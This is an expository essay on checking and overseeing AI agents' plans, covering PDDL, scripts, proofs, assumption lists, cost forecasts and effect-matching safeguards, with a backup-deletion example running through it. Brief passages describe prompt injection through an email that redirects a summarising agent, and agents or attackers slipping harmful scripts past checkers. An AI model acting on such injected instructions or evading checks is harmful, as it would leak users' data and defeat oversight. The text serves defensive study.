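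Checking a flat PDDL plan takes one pass through the list. Checking a flat list of actions against an HTN is much harder, because the checker has to decide whether the methods could have produced that list. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) notes that this problem, called plan verification, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. It stays NP-hard even if every task is already a basic action and the ordering constraints form simple star shapes. Part of the difficulty is that the same action may serve several tasks, so the checker has to match each occurrence to a task. Deciding whether a plan exists can be harder still. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), that question is decidable when the tasks have a fixed order, and NP-complete when the network contains only basic actions and the planner may choose what they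 apply to.

Most of the difficulty disappears if the planner outputs the tree along with the list of actions. The checker can then compare each branch with the method it names and run the actions through the usual state check. So a team that wants to review hierarchical plans should store the tree as well as the actions. It may need its own tools, since the original PDDL's syntax for hierarchies never caught on. Fox and Long attributed this to deep differences between hierarchical planners, whose domain descriptions often mixed advice about solving problems with the physics of the domain.

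### Who writes the model

Few of the people who give tasks to agents know PDDL, the language of the domain and problem files. Language models can write these files for them, but the older results were discouraging. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave models a domain file and a description in English and asked for the problem file. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A program then compared each answer with a reference file and accepted any file that described the same task, even if it was written differently.

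GPT-4o's files were syntactically correct 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers trained for the job, described the right task 34.2% of the time. Many of the errors were fairly shallow. The models kept adding object types that the domain didn't use, probably because other versions of the same puzzles have them, and accuracy rose a lot when the researchers ignored this error.

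In their review *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) still cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for verifying agents' plans, but newer models do far better on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on samples of up to 60 problems, with up to two rounds of repair. They accepted a file if it was well formed, a planner could solve it, VAL validated the solution, and a language model critic judged the file faithful to the description.

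| Study | Model | Tasks | Passed automatic checks | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Planetarium | 94% (solvable) | 25% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Planetarium sample | 50–58% | 27–42% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Planetarium sample | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Planetarium sample | 100% | 100% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | PDDL 2.1 | 97–98% | 7–13% |
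| Rosa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | PDDL 2.1 | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The low match rates for PDDL 2.1 are hard to interpret. The Planetarium comparison allows for different ways of stating the same goal, but for PDDL 2.1 Rosa and colleagues had only a stricter test, which a file fails if it differs from the reference in anything except object names and order. They point out that a file can fail this test and still be a reasonable account of the task. Some of the errors they describe are real, though, such as a missing metric, and a planner can still solve a problem without one. The critic wasn't reliable either. In runs with GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, the researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13.

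Automatic checks can catch an omission that makes a task impossible but miss one that makes it easier. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return a planner's error messages to the model so that it can correct its file. In their example, the model leaves out the fact that two locations are connected, so no truck can move and the planner finds no solution. The model then adds the missing fact. Leaving `has-copy` out of the `remove` action makes the task easier, so the planner succeeds and returns no error message.

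Repair could even make a good precondition useless. If the domain does require a copy, the planner will fail on the ledger, and the quickest way to clear the error is to add the false statement `(has-copy ledger-2019)` to the initial facts. Jiang et al. and Rosa et al. both tell the model to preserve the meaning of the task. Even so, on one set of tasks, repair lowered the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. It would be safer for a program to generate the initial facts by comparing the folders on the drive and listing those that have copies, so that the model would not need to edit them.

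Balyo and colleagues divide the work in this way to test video games. Experts write the domain once and can reuse it for hundreds of tests, the initial state comes from the game, and a language model translates only the goal. The researchers gave six models from 2025 a set of 90 goals, most of them written by colleagues who had never used PDDL. The domains could not express half of the goals, and the right answer for those was to say so. The models were correct on 92% to 96% of all the goals, but each still wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 that the domains could not express. In the backup example, the user might ask the agent to free 500 GB and keep whatever the law requires. The domain has no predicate for legal duties. If the model drops that half of the request and translates the rest, the validator cannot detect the omission.

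Using separate models to write a plan and its specification makes it less likely that both contain the same mistake. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) uses one language model to write a farm robot's mission and another to write a specification of it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. A model checker then searches every possible run of the mission for violations of the specification. The two models don't communicate, because even trivial exchanges between them introduced bias. Before the check, software generates example runs that satisfy the specification, and either a person or a model from another company judges whether these fit the request. This helps when one model misreads the request, but if the request never mentions that some folders may be the only copy, both models will probably leave that out.

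Translation can also reduce accuracy. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to convert English plans into formal models for a model checker. This method classified plans as valid or invalid with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 96.3%, excluding the 7% of cases that produced no usable verdict. GPT-5 scored 99.65% when it judged the plans itself. Some of the formal models also passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. On plans this simple, the benefit of translation is that other people can inspect the formal model and repeat the check.

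### Language models as planners

A language model can also do the planner's job if the files are correct. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks across eight domains, gave models the PDDL but no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps.

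With random strings in place of all the names, Gemini solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, while the classical planners' results were unaffected. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains even with scrambled names. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks with scrambled names, so familiarity with the domains doesn't explain much of its success. The classical planners had one processor core and half an hour per task, and used far less energy than the language models.

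Validation is more useful for a language model's plans than for a classical planner's, because a classical planner is designed to produce valid plans and a language model may not. The plan validator VAL can separate valid plans from invalid ones with very little computation.

Agents that act without writing the whole plan first give up that advantage. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked the answers against PDDL that the models never saw. When models had to submit a complete plan, the best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. The step-by-step setting was no harder, because an agent could have fetched the description, written a complete plan and then carried it out. The agents mostly acted without checking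 the current state. One of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was already dated, so current models would probably score higher.

Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. The backup task becomes unsolvable if the goal lists all thirty folders, `remove` requires a copy, and the domain has no action for making one. A model that fails to notice this will propose a plan anyway. The validator will reject it, but that only shows that this plan fails, and the user may keep asking for others.

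### When a formal plan is worth writing

The main argument for formal plans is that their meaning doesn't depend on the reader. The planner, the validator and the reviewer's software all compute the same final state from the same files, and a failed check shows which step failed and which fact was missing. Improvements also last, because once someone has added `has-copy` to the domain, the rule covers every later clean-up, even if the reviewer has never thought about sole copies.

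Mistakes in a domain file also last. If the file lacks the precondition that another copy exists, the validator will pass every plan that deletes a sole copy, and a reviewer who sees the word "valid" may look less carefully than one who sees three lines of prose. Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem. It gets worse if the reviewer can't read the file well enough to notice what is missing, and no file lists every condition that might matter.

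Much of the work people give to agents has no domain file. Nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of replying to a client or reorganising a team's documents, and Howey and colleagues noted that some goals are too political, ambiguous or changeable for any planning language. Having an expert write a domain file is easier to justify where a few actions recur often and some of them can't be undone, as with deleting backups from a company drive. The domain file above is a dozen lines long, and protecting the ledger takes one more predicate, one more precondition and a reliable list of which folders have copies.

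## Programs and scripts as plans

A plan written as a program doesn't need a domain file, because the programming language already defines what each line does. A computer runs the same text the reviewer read, in the order written. The agents that Oota and colleagues tested often failed to keep the steps of long plans in order. A 300-step script doesn't have that problem, although it can still stop partway if a step fails.

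### From robot plans to tool calls

Robotics researchers wrote plans as programs long before language models could. Drew McDermott, who later released PDDL, designed a Reactive Plan Language with loops, variables, interrupts and steps for sensing the world. *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior* (McDermott, 1992) explains that the notation had to be flexible enough to control a robot and transparent enough for a planner to reason about. His planner generated several imagined runs of a plan and looked for bugs, such as one command emptying a hand that another needed full. It then rewrote the program and swapped in the better version while the simulated robot was working. A human reviewer who had approved the earlier version would want to know about such a swap.

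In 2022, two robotics projects used language models to write programs for robots. In Code as Policies, the model wrote Python that called functions for perception and movement. In ProgPrompt, it wrote the plan as a Python function, with assertions that checked the robot's surroundings before certain steps. CodeAct (2024) extended the idea to software agents, which wrote code to call tools. Most agents instead fill in a structured form for each call, usually in a format called JSON. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that writing code raised task success by up to 20% with 30% fewer turns.

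Developers now let agents write one script that calls many tools. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes such a script as a single program containing "the complete execution plan". For a data file, the script might load the table, filter the rows, compute the statistics and format the result. If the output doesn't meet the request, the model writes and runs another program. Each new program is a new plan, so approving the first shouldn't count as approving the rest.

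Patel and colleagues compared scripts with separate JSON calls in 14 models, and scripts did at least as well in 11 of them. The other three were older models that wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their scripts crashed. Scripts helped most when a task needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving out JSON calls when a task needed about 70, but with a script it made all 100 calls on the largest task.

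The tools in these tests were stand-ins that only echoed their inputs. When one call depended on the result of another, the model worked out the result itself and wrote it into the script. In a real script, values like that may be guesses about what an earlier step will return, so reviewers should look for them.

### The backup plan as a script

For the backup drive, an agent might write this:

```
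import shutil, time
from pathlib import Path
from drive_tools import folder_size

cutoff = time.time() - 90 * 24 * 60 * 60
freed = 0

for folder in Path("/company/backups").iterdir():
    if folder.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
        freed += folder_size(folder)
        shutil.rmtree(folder)

print("Freed", freed / 1e9, "GB")
```

The three-line prose plan didn't specify what "old" and "remove" meant, but the script does. A folder is old if its last-modified time is more than 90 days ago. The script removes it with `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without using the recycle bin. The reader can also see that the loop covers everything directly inside the backup directory and never stops for confirmation.

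A reader who can see the age rule can question it. On most systems, a folder's last-modified time changes when someone adds, deletes or renames a file directly inside it, but not when someone edits an existing file. So a folder could count as old even if someone edited the accounts in it yesterday.

The reviewer can't tell from the script which folders the rule selects. The name ledger-2019 doesn't appear in it, because the computer works out the list when the script runs. The list also depends on the date, so a script approved on Friday and run on Monday may delete a folder that passed 90 days over the weekend. Running the loop without the deletion would print the names. Or the agent could write the thirty names into the script, where the reviewer might notice the ledger. But neither version would show that the drive holds the only copy of the ledger.

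Comments and descriptions need to be checked separately from the code, because the computer ignores them. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer gives the example of a user who wants to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. To make one call instead of two, the model may delete `*.txt`, which means every text file, while the step's description still names only the two files.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

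A company might want software that reads each script and reports whether it could ever delete a protected folder. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits such software. It covers properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If the programming language can express any computation, no procedure can always finish and correctly decide whether a program has such a property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples that matter for agents: whether a program accesses only approved interfaces, and whether it stays within a refund limit.

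No checker can decide, for every script, whether running it would delete ledger-2019. For any program M, we can write a script that runs M in isolation and then deletes the ledger. That script deletes the ledger exactly when M finishes, so such a checker could decide, for any program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved. It passed every test of up to a million steps.

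The theorem rules out less than people sometimes suppose:

- It applies to a checker that must handle every program, and any particular script may be easy to settle. The backup script has one deletion, inside one loop over a finite directory.
- A checker may reject some harmless scripts or leave some undecided. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every plan. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.
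- A checker can confirm harm by running the script until the harm occurs. What it can't do, for every harmless script, is confirm that harm will never occur.
- If only the first so many steps matter, the question becomes decidable, though any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some plans. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also find that safety is decidable for agents with bounded memory and running time, but PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long on the worst cases.

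In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that most of the difficult cases had been built to be difficult. This is reassuring if an agent makes honest mistakes, but much less so if an agent or attacker is trying to get a harmful script past the checker.

Pérez-Acle assumes a gatekeeper that knows the rule and can read the whole program, so only the computation is hard. But the backup script loses the ledger because of a fact about the drive that unlimited computing power applied to the script's text wouldn't reveal. For ordinary clean-up work, missing facts are probably a bigger problem than undecidability.

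### Code the reviewer can't see

The backup script imports `folder_size` from the `drive_tools` module. The name suggests that the function measures a folder, but the reviewer can't tell whether it also empties a cache or deletes temporary files. If the agent had replaced the whole loop with `drive_tools.clean_up(days=90)`, the reviewer would know little more than they did from the prose plan.

The code that a script calls can also change after the review. A team can lock a library to an exact version, but a remote service may behave differently tomorrow without any change to the script. Even a familiar command name may be misleading, because a user can define `rm` as a shortcut for something else.

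Two scripts can also interfere with each other. Suppose one script deletes photos-a after confirming that photos-b exists, and another deletes photos-b after confirming that photos-a exists. Each script is safe alone, but if they run at the same time, both may check before either deletes, and the company loses both copies. Franco and Gershenson show more generally that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

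### A language model inside the script

Suppose the agent tries to be more careful and adds a condition before the deletion:

```
if ask_model("Is this folder still needed?", folder) == "no":
```

The reviewer can read the question, but nobody can read the answers in advance. The answers may vary between runs, and a folder's contents can influence them. An old note in ledger-2019 reading "superseded, ignore" might be enough to get the accounts deleted.

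A reviewer can still work out the worst case. If the model answers "no" every time, the script deletes the same thirty folders as before, so the new line can only reduce the damage. If the script instead deleted whatever path the model returned, or ran code that the model wrote on the spot, the worst case would be anything the script has permission to do.

Meijer uses this kind of limit against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. His example is an agent that summarises email, where one message contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. If the model acts one call at a time, it may follow that instruction. In Meijer's design, the model writes the whole workflow before it sees any email, and a later model call produces the summary. The malicious message can still spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends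 the summary anywhere.

### Smaller languages

A plan is easier to check when it is written in a more restricted language. Meijer's workflows are lists of named steps, and each step calls one tool from a fixed set and specifies the next step. Software checks the workflow before running it. For example, if a policy forbids sending inbox data to email addresses outside the company, the checker searches the workflow for any path by which that could happen. In a talk, Meijer proposed checking agents' plans against business rules with SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. He considers languages like Python fundamentally unsuitable for this approach.

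Some restricted languages allow a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before it starts. Every program then finishes, so the trick of running M first no longer works. Some questions remain undecidable because a checker may still have to consider infinitely many possible inputs, but a drive with forty folders gives it only finitely many cases to check. The Linux kernel takes a similar approach with eBPF programs, which users can load into the running kernel. A verifier rejects any program it can't show will finish and use memory safely, including some harmless ones.

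Behaviour trees, which game developers and roboticists use to control characters and machines, restrict how steps combine. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node tries its branches until one succeeds. For each old folder, the tree could be:

```
sequence
  fallback
    folder has a copy?
    copy folder to archive
  delete folder
```

A reader who has never programmed can see that the tree is meant to delete the ledger only after copying it. But each line at the end of a branch stands for ordinary code that the tree doesn't show. If the copying code reports success when the archive is full, the tree will delete the ledger even though no copy exists.

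### Types and permissions

Programmers can also put the rule about copies into types, the categories that determine which values a function accepts. Suppose the company's delete function accepts only a `CopiedFolder`, and the only way to create one is to call a function that compares a folder with its copy. A type checker would then reject the backup script without running it, because the loop passes an ordinary folder. It would also reject a script that deletes an unneeded folder with no copy. The protection depends on the comparison function being correct, and many languages let a programmer override the types.

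With permissions, a reviewer does not have to predict what the script will do. The author declares that the script may read the backup directory and write to a log, and the operating system refuses everything else. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, and the limits also apply to functions whose code the reviewer never saw. But a clean-up script needs permission to delete backups, and that permission includes ledger-2019 unless somebody has protected it separately.

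### Checks on commands and edits

Simple checks can catch many mistakes in an agent's commands before they run. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands, of which 1,986 were valid. The rest were made by corrupting commands in known ways, such as inventing a program name or an option. The checker tested whether the shell could parse the command, whether the program existed, and whether its help pages listed the options.

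The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking only the syntax and the program's name caught half of the errors without any false alarms. All the false alarms involved real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. Declining to judge the most ambiguous options cut the false alarm rate to 7.0%. A check typically took under three milliseconds, so an agent could run one before every command.

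It's unclear how much this checker would help real agents. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits that a model had written, and all of them were valid. The checker also doesn't test whether a command is a good idea. It would accept `rm -r /company/backups/ledger-2019`, which has correct syntax, a real program and a real option.

His second experiment is more worrying for anyone who approves a plan and runs it later. He took 640 edits to 224 Python files and wrote each in several formats that agents use. He then reindented code or added or removed lines above the edit, as a colleague might between review and execution. Because he had fixed the intended result in advance, he could detect edits that landed in the wrong place without raising an error.

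| How the edit locates its target | Correct after the file changed | Wrong, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Surrounding lines (unified diff) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits that quoted the old code often failed, but the agent received an error and could try again. Edits by line number nearly always overwrote the wrong lines and reported success. Edits that replaced a whole function by name hit the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contained two functions with the same name. Approximate matching looks like the best compromise, but when one of its edits had to change several places, the edit went wrong without an error 39.3% of the time.

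Althoubi also built a tool that refuses to apply an edit unless one match is clearly better than any other. It made one undetected mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single-place edits to changed files, while approximate matching applied 98%.

The same weakness can affect the backup script. Suppose the reviewer notices ledger-2019 and asks the agent to keep it, and the agent writes a loop that skips the nineteenth folder in alphabetical order, which is the ledger. Before the script runs, somebody adds a folder called archive-test, which sorts ahead of the ledger. The ledger is now the twentieth folder, so the script deletes it, even though the code is the same as when the reviewer approved it. Skipping the folder by name would have kept the ledger.

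### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest check on a script is a proof that it has some property, in a form that a small program can verify. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that 239 test programs that use the libraries will exit normally on any input under 64 MB. They assume that each program is single-threaded, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The libraries may still have bugs that the test programs don't reach.

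In November 2026, Google DeepMind went beyond proving that software won't crash. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that proved security properties of the machine code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Software checks the proofs, so nobody has to read their roughly 6.5 million lines. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to trust. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has proved about it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the bottleneck moving to the choice of specifications, models and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

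Even a correct proof that the backup script never crashes wouldn't help the reviewer, since the script can delete the ledger without crashing. A specification that requires 500 GB of free space wouldn't help either, because a script could meet it by wiping the drive. Meijer addresses a similar problem with a frame condition, which requires everything outside the request to stay as it was. That would rule out deleting the ten newer folders, but not ledger-2019, because the request covers old folders, including the ledger.

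A specification could prevent this error by requiring that whenever the script deletes a folder, another folder with the same contents exists at that moment and remains afterwards. No one could prove that the script above meets this requirement, and the failed attempt would reveal the missing check. An agent could then add the check and prove that the corrected script meets the requirement, provided that someone had thought to specify it.

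## Stated assumptions, expected effects and budgets

Somebody has to think of the rule about copies before a validator or a proof can enforce it. One easy way to prompt that thought is to have the planner annotate each step with its assumptions, expected effects and resource budget. These notes can accompany steps written in prose, PDDL or code. Each kind of note is easy to confuse with something similar.

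An assumption is something the planner treats as true without anyone having checked it, while a precondition, like those in a PDDL domain file, is something a program checks before the step can run. "Every old folder has another copy" is a precondition if software looks for the copies, and an assumption if the agent takes them to exist without checking.

An expected effect is a change the plan should make, as distinct from the user's goal. Here the goal is to free up space, and the expected effect is that thirty folders disappear. The planner should also state that nothing else will change. Otherwise, the plan could make an extra change without contradicting the annotation.

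A budget limits what an agent may spend on a job, while an estimate predicts what the job will cost. If an agent estimates 40 cents and the job costs $3, the estimate was wrong. If the budget was $2, the software that should have stopped the agent didn't work.

The backup plan with all of these filled in might look like this:

```
Goal: free space on the company drive

1. Find the folders last modified more than 90 days ago.
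   Assumption: the date shows when the contents last changed.
               Not checked.
   Expected effect: none. This step only reads.

2. Delete them.
   Assumption: every old folder has another copy. Not checked.
   Expected effect: 30 folders gone, nothing else changed.
   Budget: 30 deletions.

3. Report the space freed.
   Expected effect: one message to the user.

Whole plan
   Estimate: 4 minutes, $0.40
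   Budget: 15 minutes, $2
```

The budget doesn't protect ledger-2019, because deleting it counts as one of the thirty permitted deletions. The budget would help if another folder passed 90 days over the weekend, as long as the software counts the folders before it starts deleting. If it counts as it deletes, it will stop after thirty deletions, which may include the wrong folder.

The expected effect doesn't help either. Like Meijer's frame condition, it protects only what the request doesn't cover.

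The assumption under step 2 is the one that exposes the problem, because it is false, and only because of ledger-2019. A reviewer who asks the agent to check it will get back that one name. But the ledger's name doesn't appear in the assumption, so a reviewer may read it and move on. Experiments on reviewers are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Causal links and signposts

Some automated planners record causal links, which provide a systematic way to find a plan's assumptions. Each link connects a step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs it. If a plan copies the ledger and then removes the original, a link labelled "the ledger has a copy" runs from the copying step to the removal, and no step in between may destroy that copy. When no step in the plan makes the fact true, the link starts from the initial state instead, and the fact is an assumption of the plan. In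 the original backup plan, all thirty links for copies start from the initial state.

A monitor built from the plan's rationale can also check the linked facts while they still matter and ignore everything else. If a colleague empties the archive before the deletions start, the monitor should raise an alarm then, because an alarm after the agent has deleted the folders would be too late to be useful.

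Planners at RAND, an American research institute, reached a similar idea from military strategy. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method they developed for the US Army, whose plans had relied on extrapolating trends. It defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and counts an assumption as important if the plans would have to change significantly were it false. By this definition, the assumption that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces wasn't important, even though the Army had spent a great deal preparing to do so, because its plans would have stood if it fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important.

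Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, his later book on the method, calls the ones to worry about "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions". An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. For each of these, the planners look for three things:

- A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. For the backups, it could be a notice that someone is about to clear the archive where the copies are.
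- A shaping action tries to affect whether the assumption holds. The agent could copy the ledger before deleting anything.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure. The agent could move the folders to a holding area for a month instead of deleting them, although this frees no space until the month is over if the holding area is on the same drive.

The RAND definition of an assumption deliberately ignores how sure anyone is of it. Dewar and colleagues count "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption because the number comes from indirect measurement. US military doctrine, as quoted in Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011), separates assumptions from facts, such as the verified locations of forces. The RAND definition has an advantage for an agent's plan because a planner who classes something as a fact will probably not check it again. A list of which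 folders have copies, for example, may have been accurate last Tuesday but be out of date now.

### Ten likely assumptions

A reviewer may find every assumption in a plan plausible and still be wrong to trust the plan. Suppose it rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Each assumption would have to be about 99.5% likely for all ten to have a 95% chance of holding.

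If all ten assumptions depend on the same inventory of the drive, they may all hold or all fail together, and the chance that all hold could be as high as 95%. That chance could be as low as 50% if no two ever fail together.

A single line can also contain many assumptions. "Every old folder has another copy" contains thirty, one for each folder. If each folder independently has a 99% chance of having a copy, the line is true only 74% of the time. Checking assumptions helps more than rewording them. In the first example, if a program confirms five of the ten assumptions, the chance that all ten hold rises from 60% to 77%.

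### Agents' forecasts of their own costs

Estimates are easier to test than assumptions, because the true figure is known when the run ends. Language model use is usually measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that providers charge for. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict their token use on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

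Each model first tried to fix every bug four times. In separate runs, the same agent could explore the code and run commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The prompt told it to break the task into stages and included one worked example. The researchers collected three predictions per task from each model and compared them with what the real runs used.

The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.39, which Sonnet 4.5 reached for output tokens (the text the model writes). Input tokens (the text it reads) were harder to predict for every model except Kimi K2, which reached 0.38. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks, so an agent's estimate can help identify tasks that use many tokens but is a poor guide to how many a particular task will use.

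Every model also underestimated its token use, most severely for input tokens. Multiplying the predictions by a constant would not correct this, because they stayed bunched together even when actual use ran into the millions. Removing the worked example didn't get rid of the bias. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, while those of Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

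Budgets are hard to estimate partly because an agent rereads its whole history at every call. If it opens a file that adds 10,000 tokens and then makes 20 more calls, that file accounts for another 200,000 input tokens, so an estimate that counts the file only once will be far too low. Chance also matters, since the most expensive of a model's four runs on the same bug typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. People's ratings of how long a bug would take a developer weren't a good guide to cost either.

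In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) forecast a run's cost from records of earlier runs instead of asking the agent. Their system separately predicts how many calls remain and how much the history will grow, then combines the predictions so that text added by one call also counts toward the cost of later calls. It updates the forecast after each call. They tested it with six models on four sets of tasks, each time comparing it with the best of four other methods, one of which was asking the agent.

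| When the system makes the forecast | TokenCast's average error against the best rival | Results inside the agent's own 90% range | Results inside TokenCast's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 2.2% higher | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| Before a call | 1.9% lower | 73.0% | 89.8% |
| During a call | 30.4% lower | 75.2% | 92.8% |
| After a call, for the rest of the task | 27.8% lower | 77.0% | 91.2% |

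A reviewer has to decide before the task starts, and at that point the more elaborate method was no better on average than its best rival. Its ranges were better calibrated than the agents' own, but about twice as wide. It also depends on having relevant records. Until it had about 20 examples of a new type of task, it did worse than asking the agent.

A reviewer is better off relying on a budget than on an estimate. A budget may not prevent much useful work, since Bai and colleagues found that a model's more expensive attempts at the same bug were hardly more successful than its cheaper ones. All the models also spent more on bugs that none of them could fix, probably because they don't recognise when to give up. But the budget shouldn't be based on the agent's own estimate, which is likely to be too low, because the agent would then run out partway through the task. If it runs out after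 deleting the original files but before checking the copies, the budget has made things worse.

Later forecasts can help adjust the ceiling. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs with stopping rules based on forecasts, the runs used 21.3% fewer tokens than under fixed limits, and the same share finished. They didn't measure whether the finished runs had solved their tasks.

### Comparing approved effects with results

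If a plan states its expected effects, software can compare them with the result. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), someone approves changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The agent's command does this, and the database reports success. But a trigger, a rule the database runs automatically, also adds a notification that nobody approved.

Their system, EffectMatch, would catch this in four steps:

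1. The application or its owner writes down the approved changes and what must stay the same.
2. Just before execution, the system checks that the approval is still current and unused. If the company has blocked the vendor since, the approval no longer counts.
3. It runs the command in a database transaction, which it can still undo, and records every change, including those the trigger makes.
4. If the changes match the approval exactly, it makes them permanent. Otherwise it reverses them and blocks any later step that depends on them.

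If the system can't establish that it saw every change, it treats the result as uncertain and blocks the later steps too. Some outside services can't hold a change for inspection, so the system can compare the change with the expected effects only after it happens. By then it can't take back an email or a payment.

The researchers tested EffectMatch on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, writing the approvals from the request and the starting data. They planted faults such as a missing change, an extra change or a wrong value. EffectMatch allowed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. An ordinary safeguard that cancels everything when a tool reports an error accepted all 117, because none of their faults produced an error. EffectMatch also made no mistakes in a wider test on 206 tasks, but the approved result for each task came from a saved correct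 run, so that test shows only that the comparison works.

When three live agents did six tasks with and without the system, all 108 runs gave correct results. The system therefore had no errors of the agents' own to catch, and its results on planted faults may not hold for subtler ones. Another test showed that checking whether an agent met its goal is a poor substitute for checking its effects. Runs that added an unrequested reminder passed all of the benchmark's own goal checks, but EffectMatch rejected every one of those runs.

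One of its experiments used 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, one clean and one with a hidden side effect. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to approve or withhold each case based on what a reviewer would see beforehand. It approved 8 of the 38 clean cases and withheld 30, and the same decisions necessarily applied to their counterparts with side effects. Any reviewer could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, because nothing in the material distinguished the paired cases. Comparing the results after execution distinguished them in all 38 pairs.

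Zhang and colleagues insist that the agent must not base the approved changes on its own command, because otherwise an agent that misread the request would approve its own misreading. In the backup plan, the agent wrote "30 folders gone, nothing else changed". Deleting the ledger fits that description exactly, so EffectMatch would allow it.

A plan works better if it states what must not change. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, which shows the user three columns for an agent working through ordinary application windows: what should become true, what must stay as it is, and what the screen currently shows. If the user postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the announcement should change and a flight booking should not. A separate verifier then checks fresh screenshots, so the agent's own report isn't enough to finish the task. A user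 who listed the 2019 accounts in the column for things that must stay as they are would have protected the ledger, if they knew which folder held the accounts.

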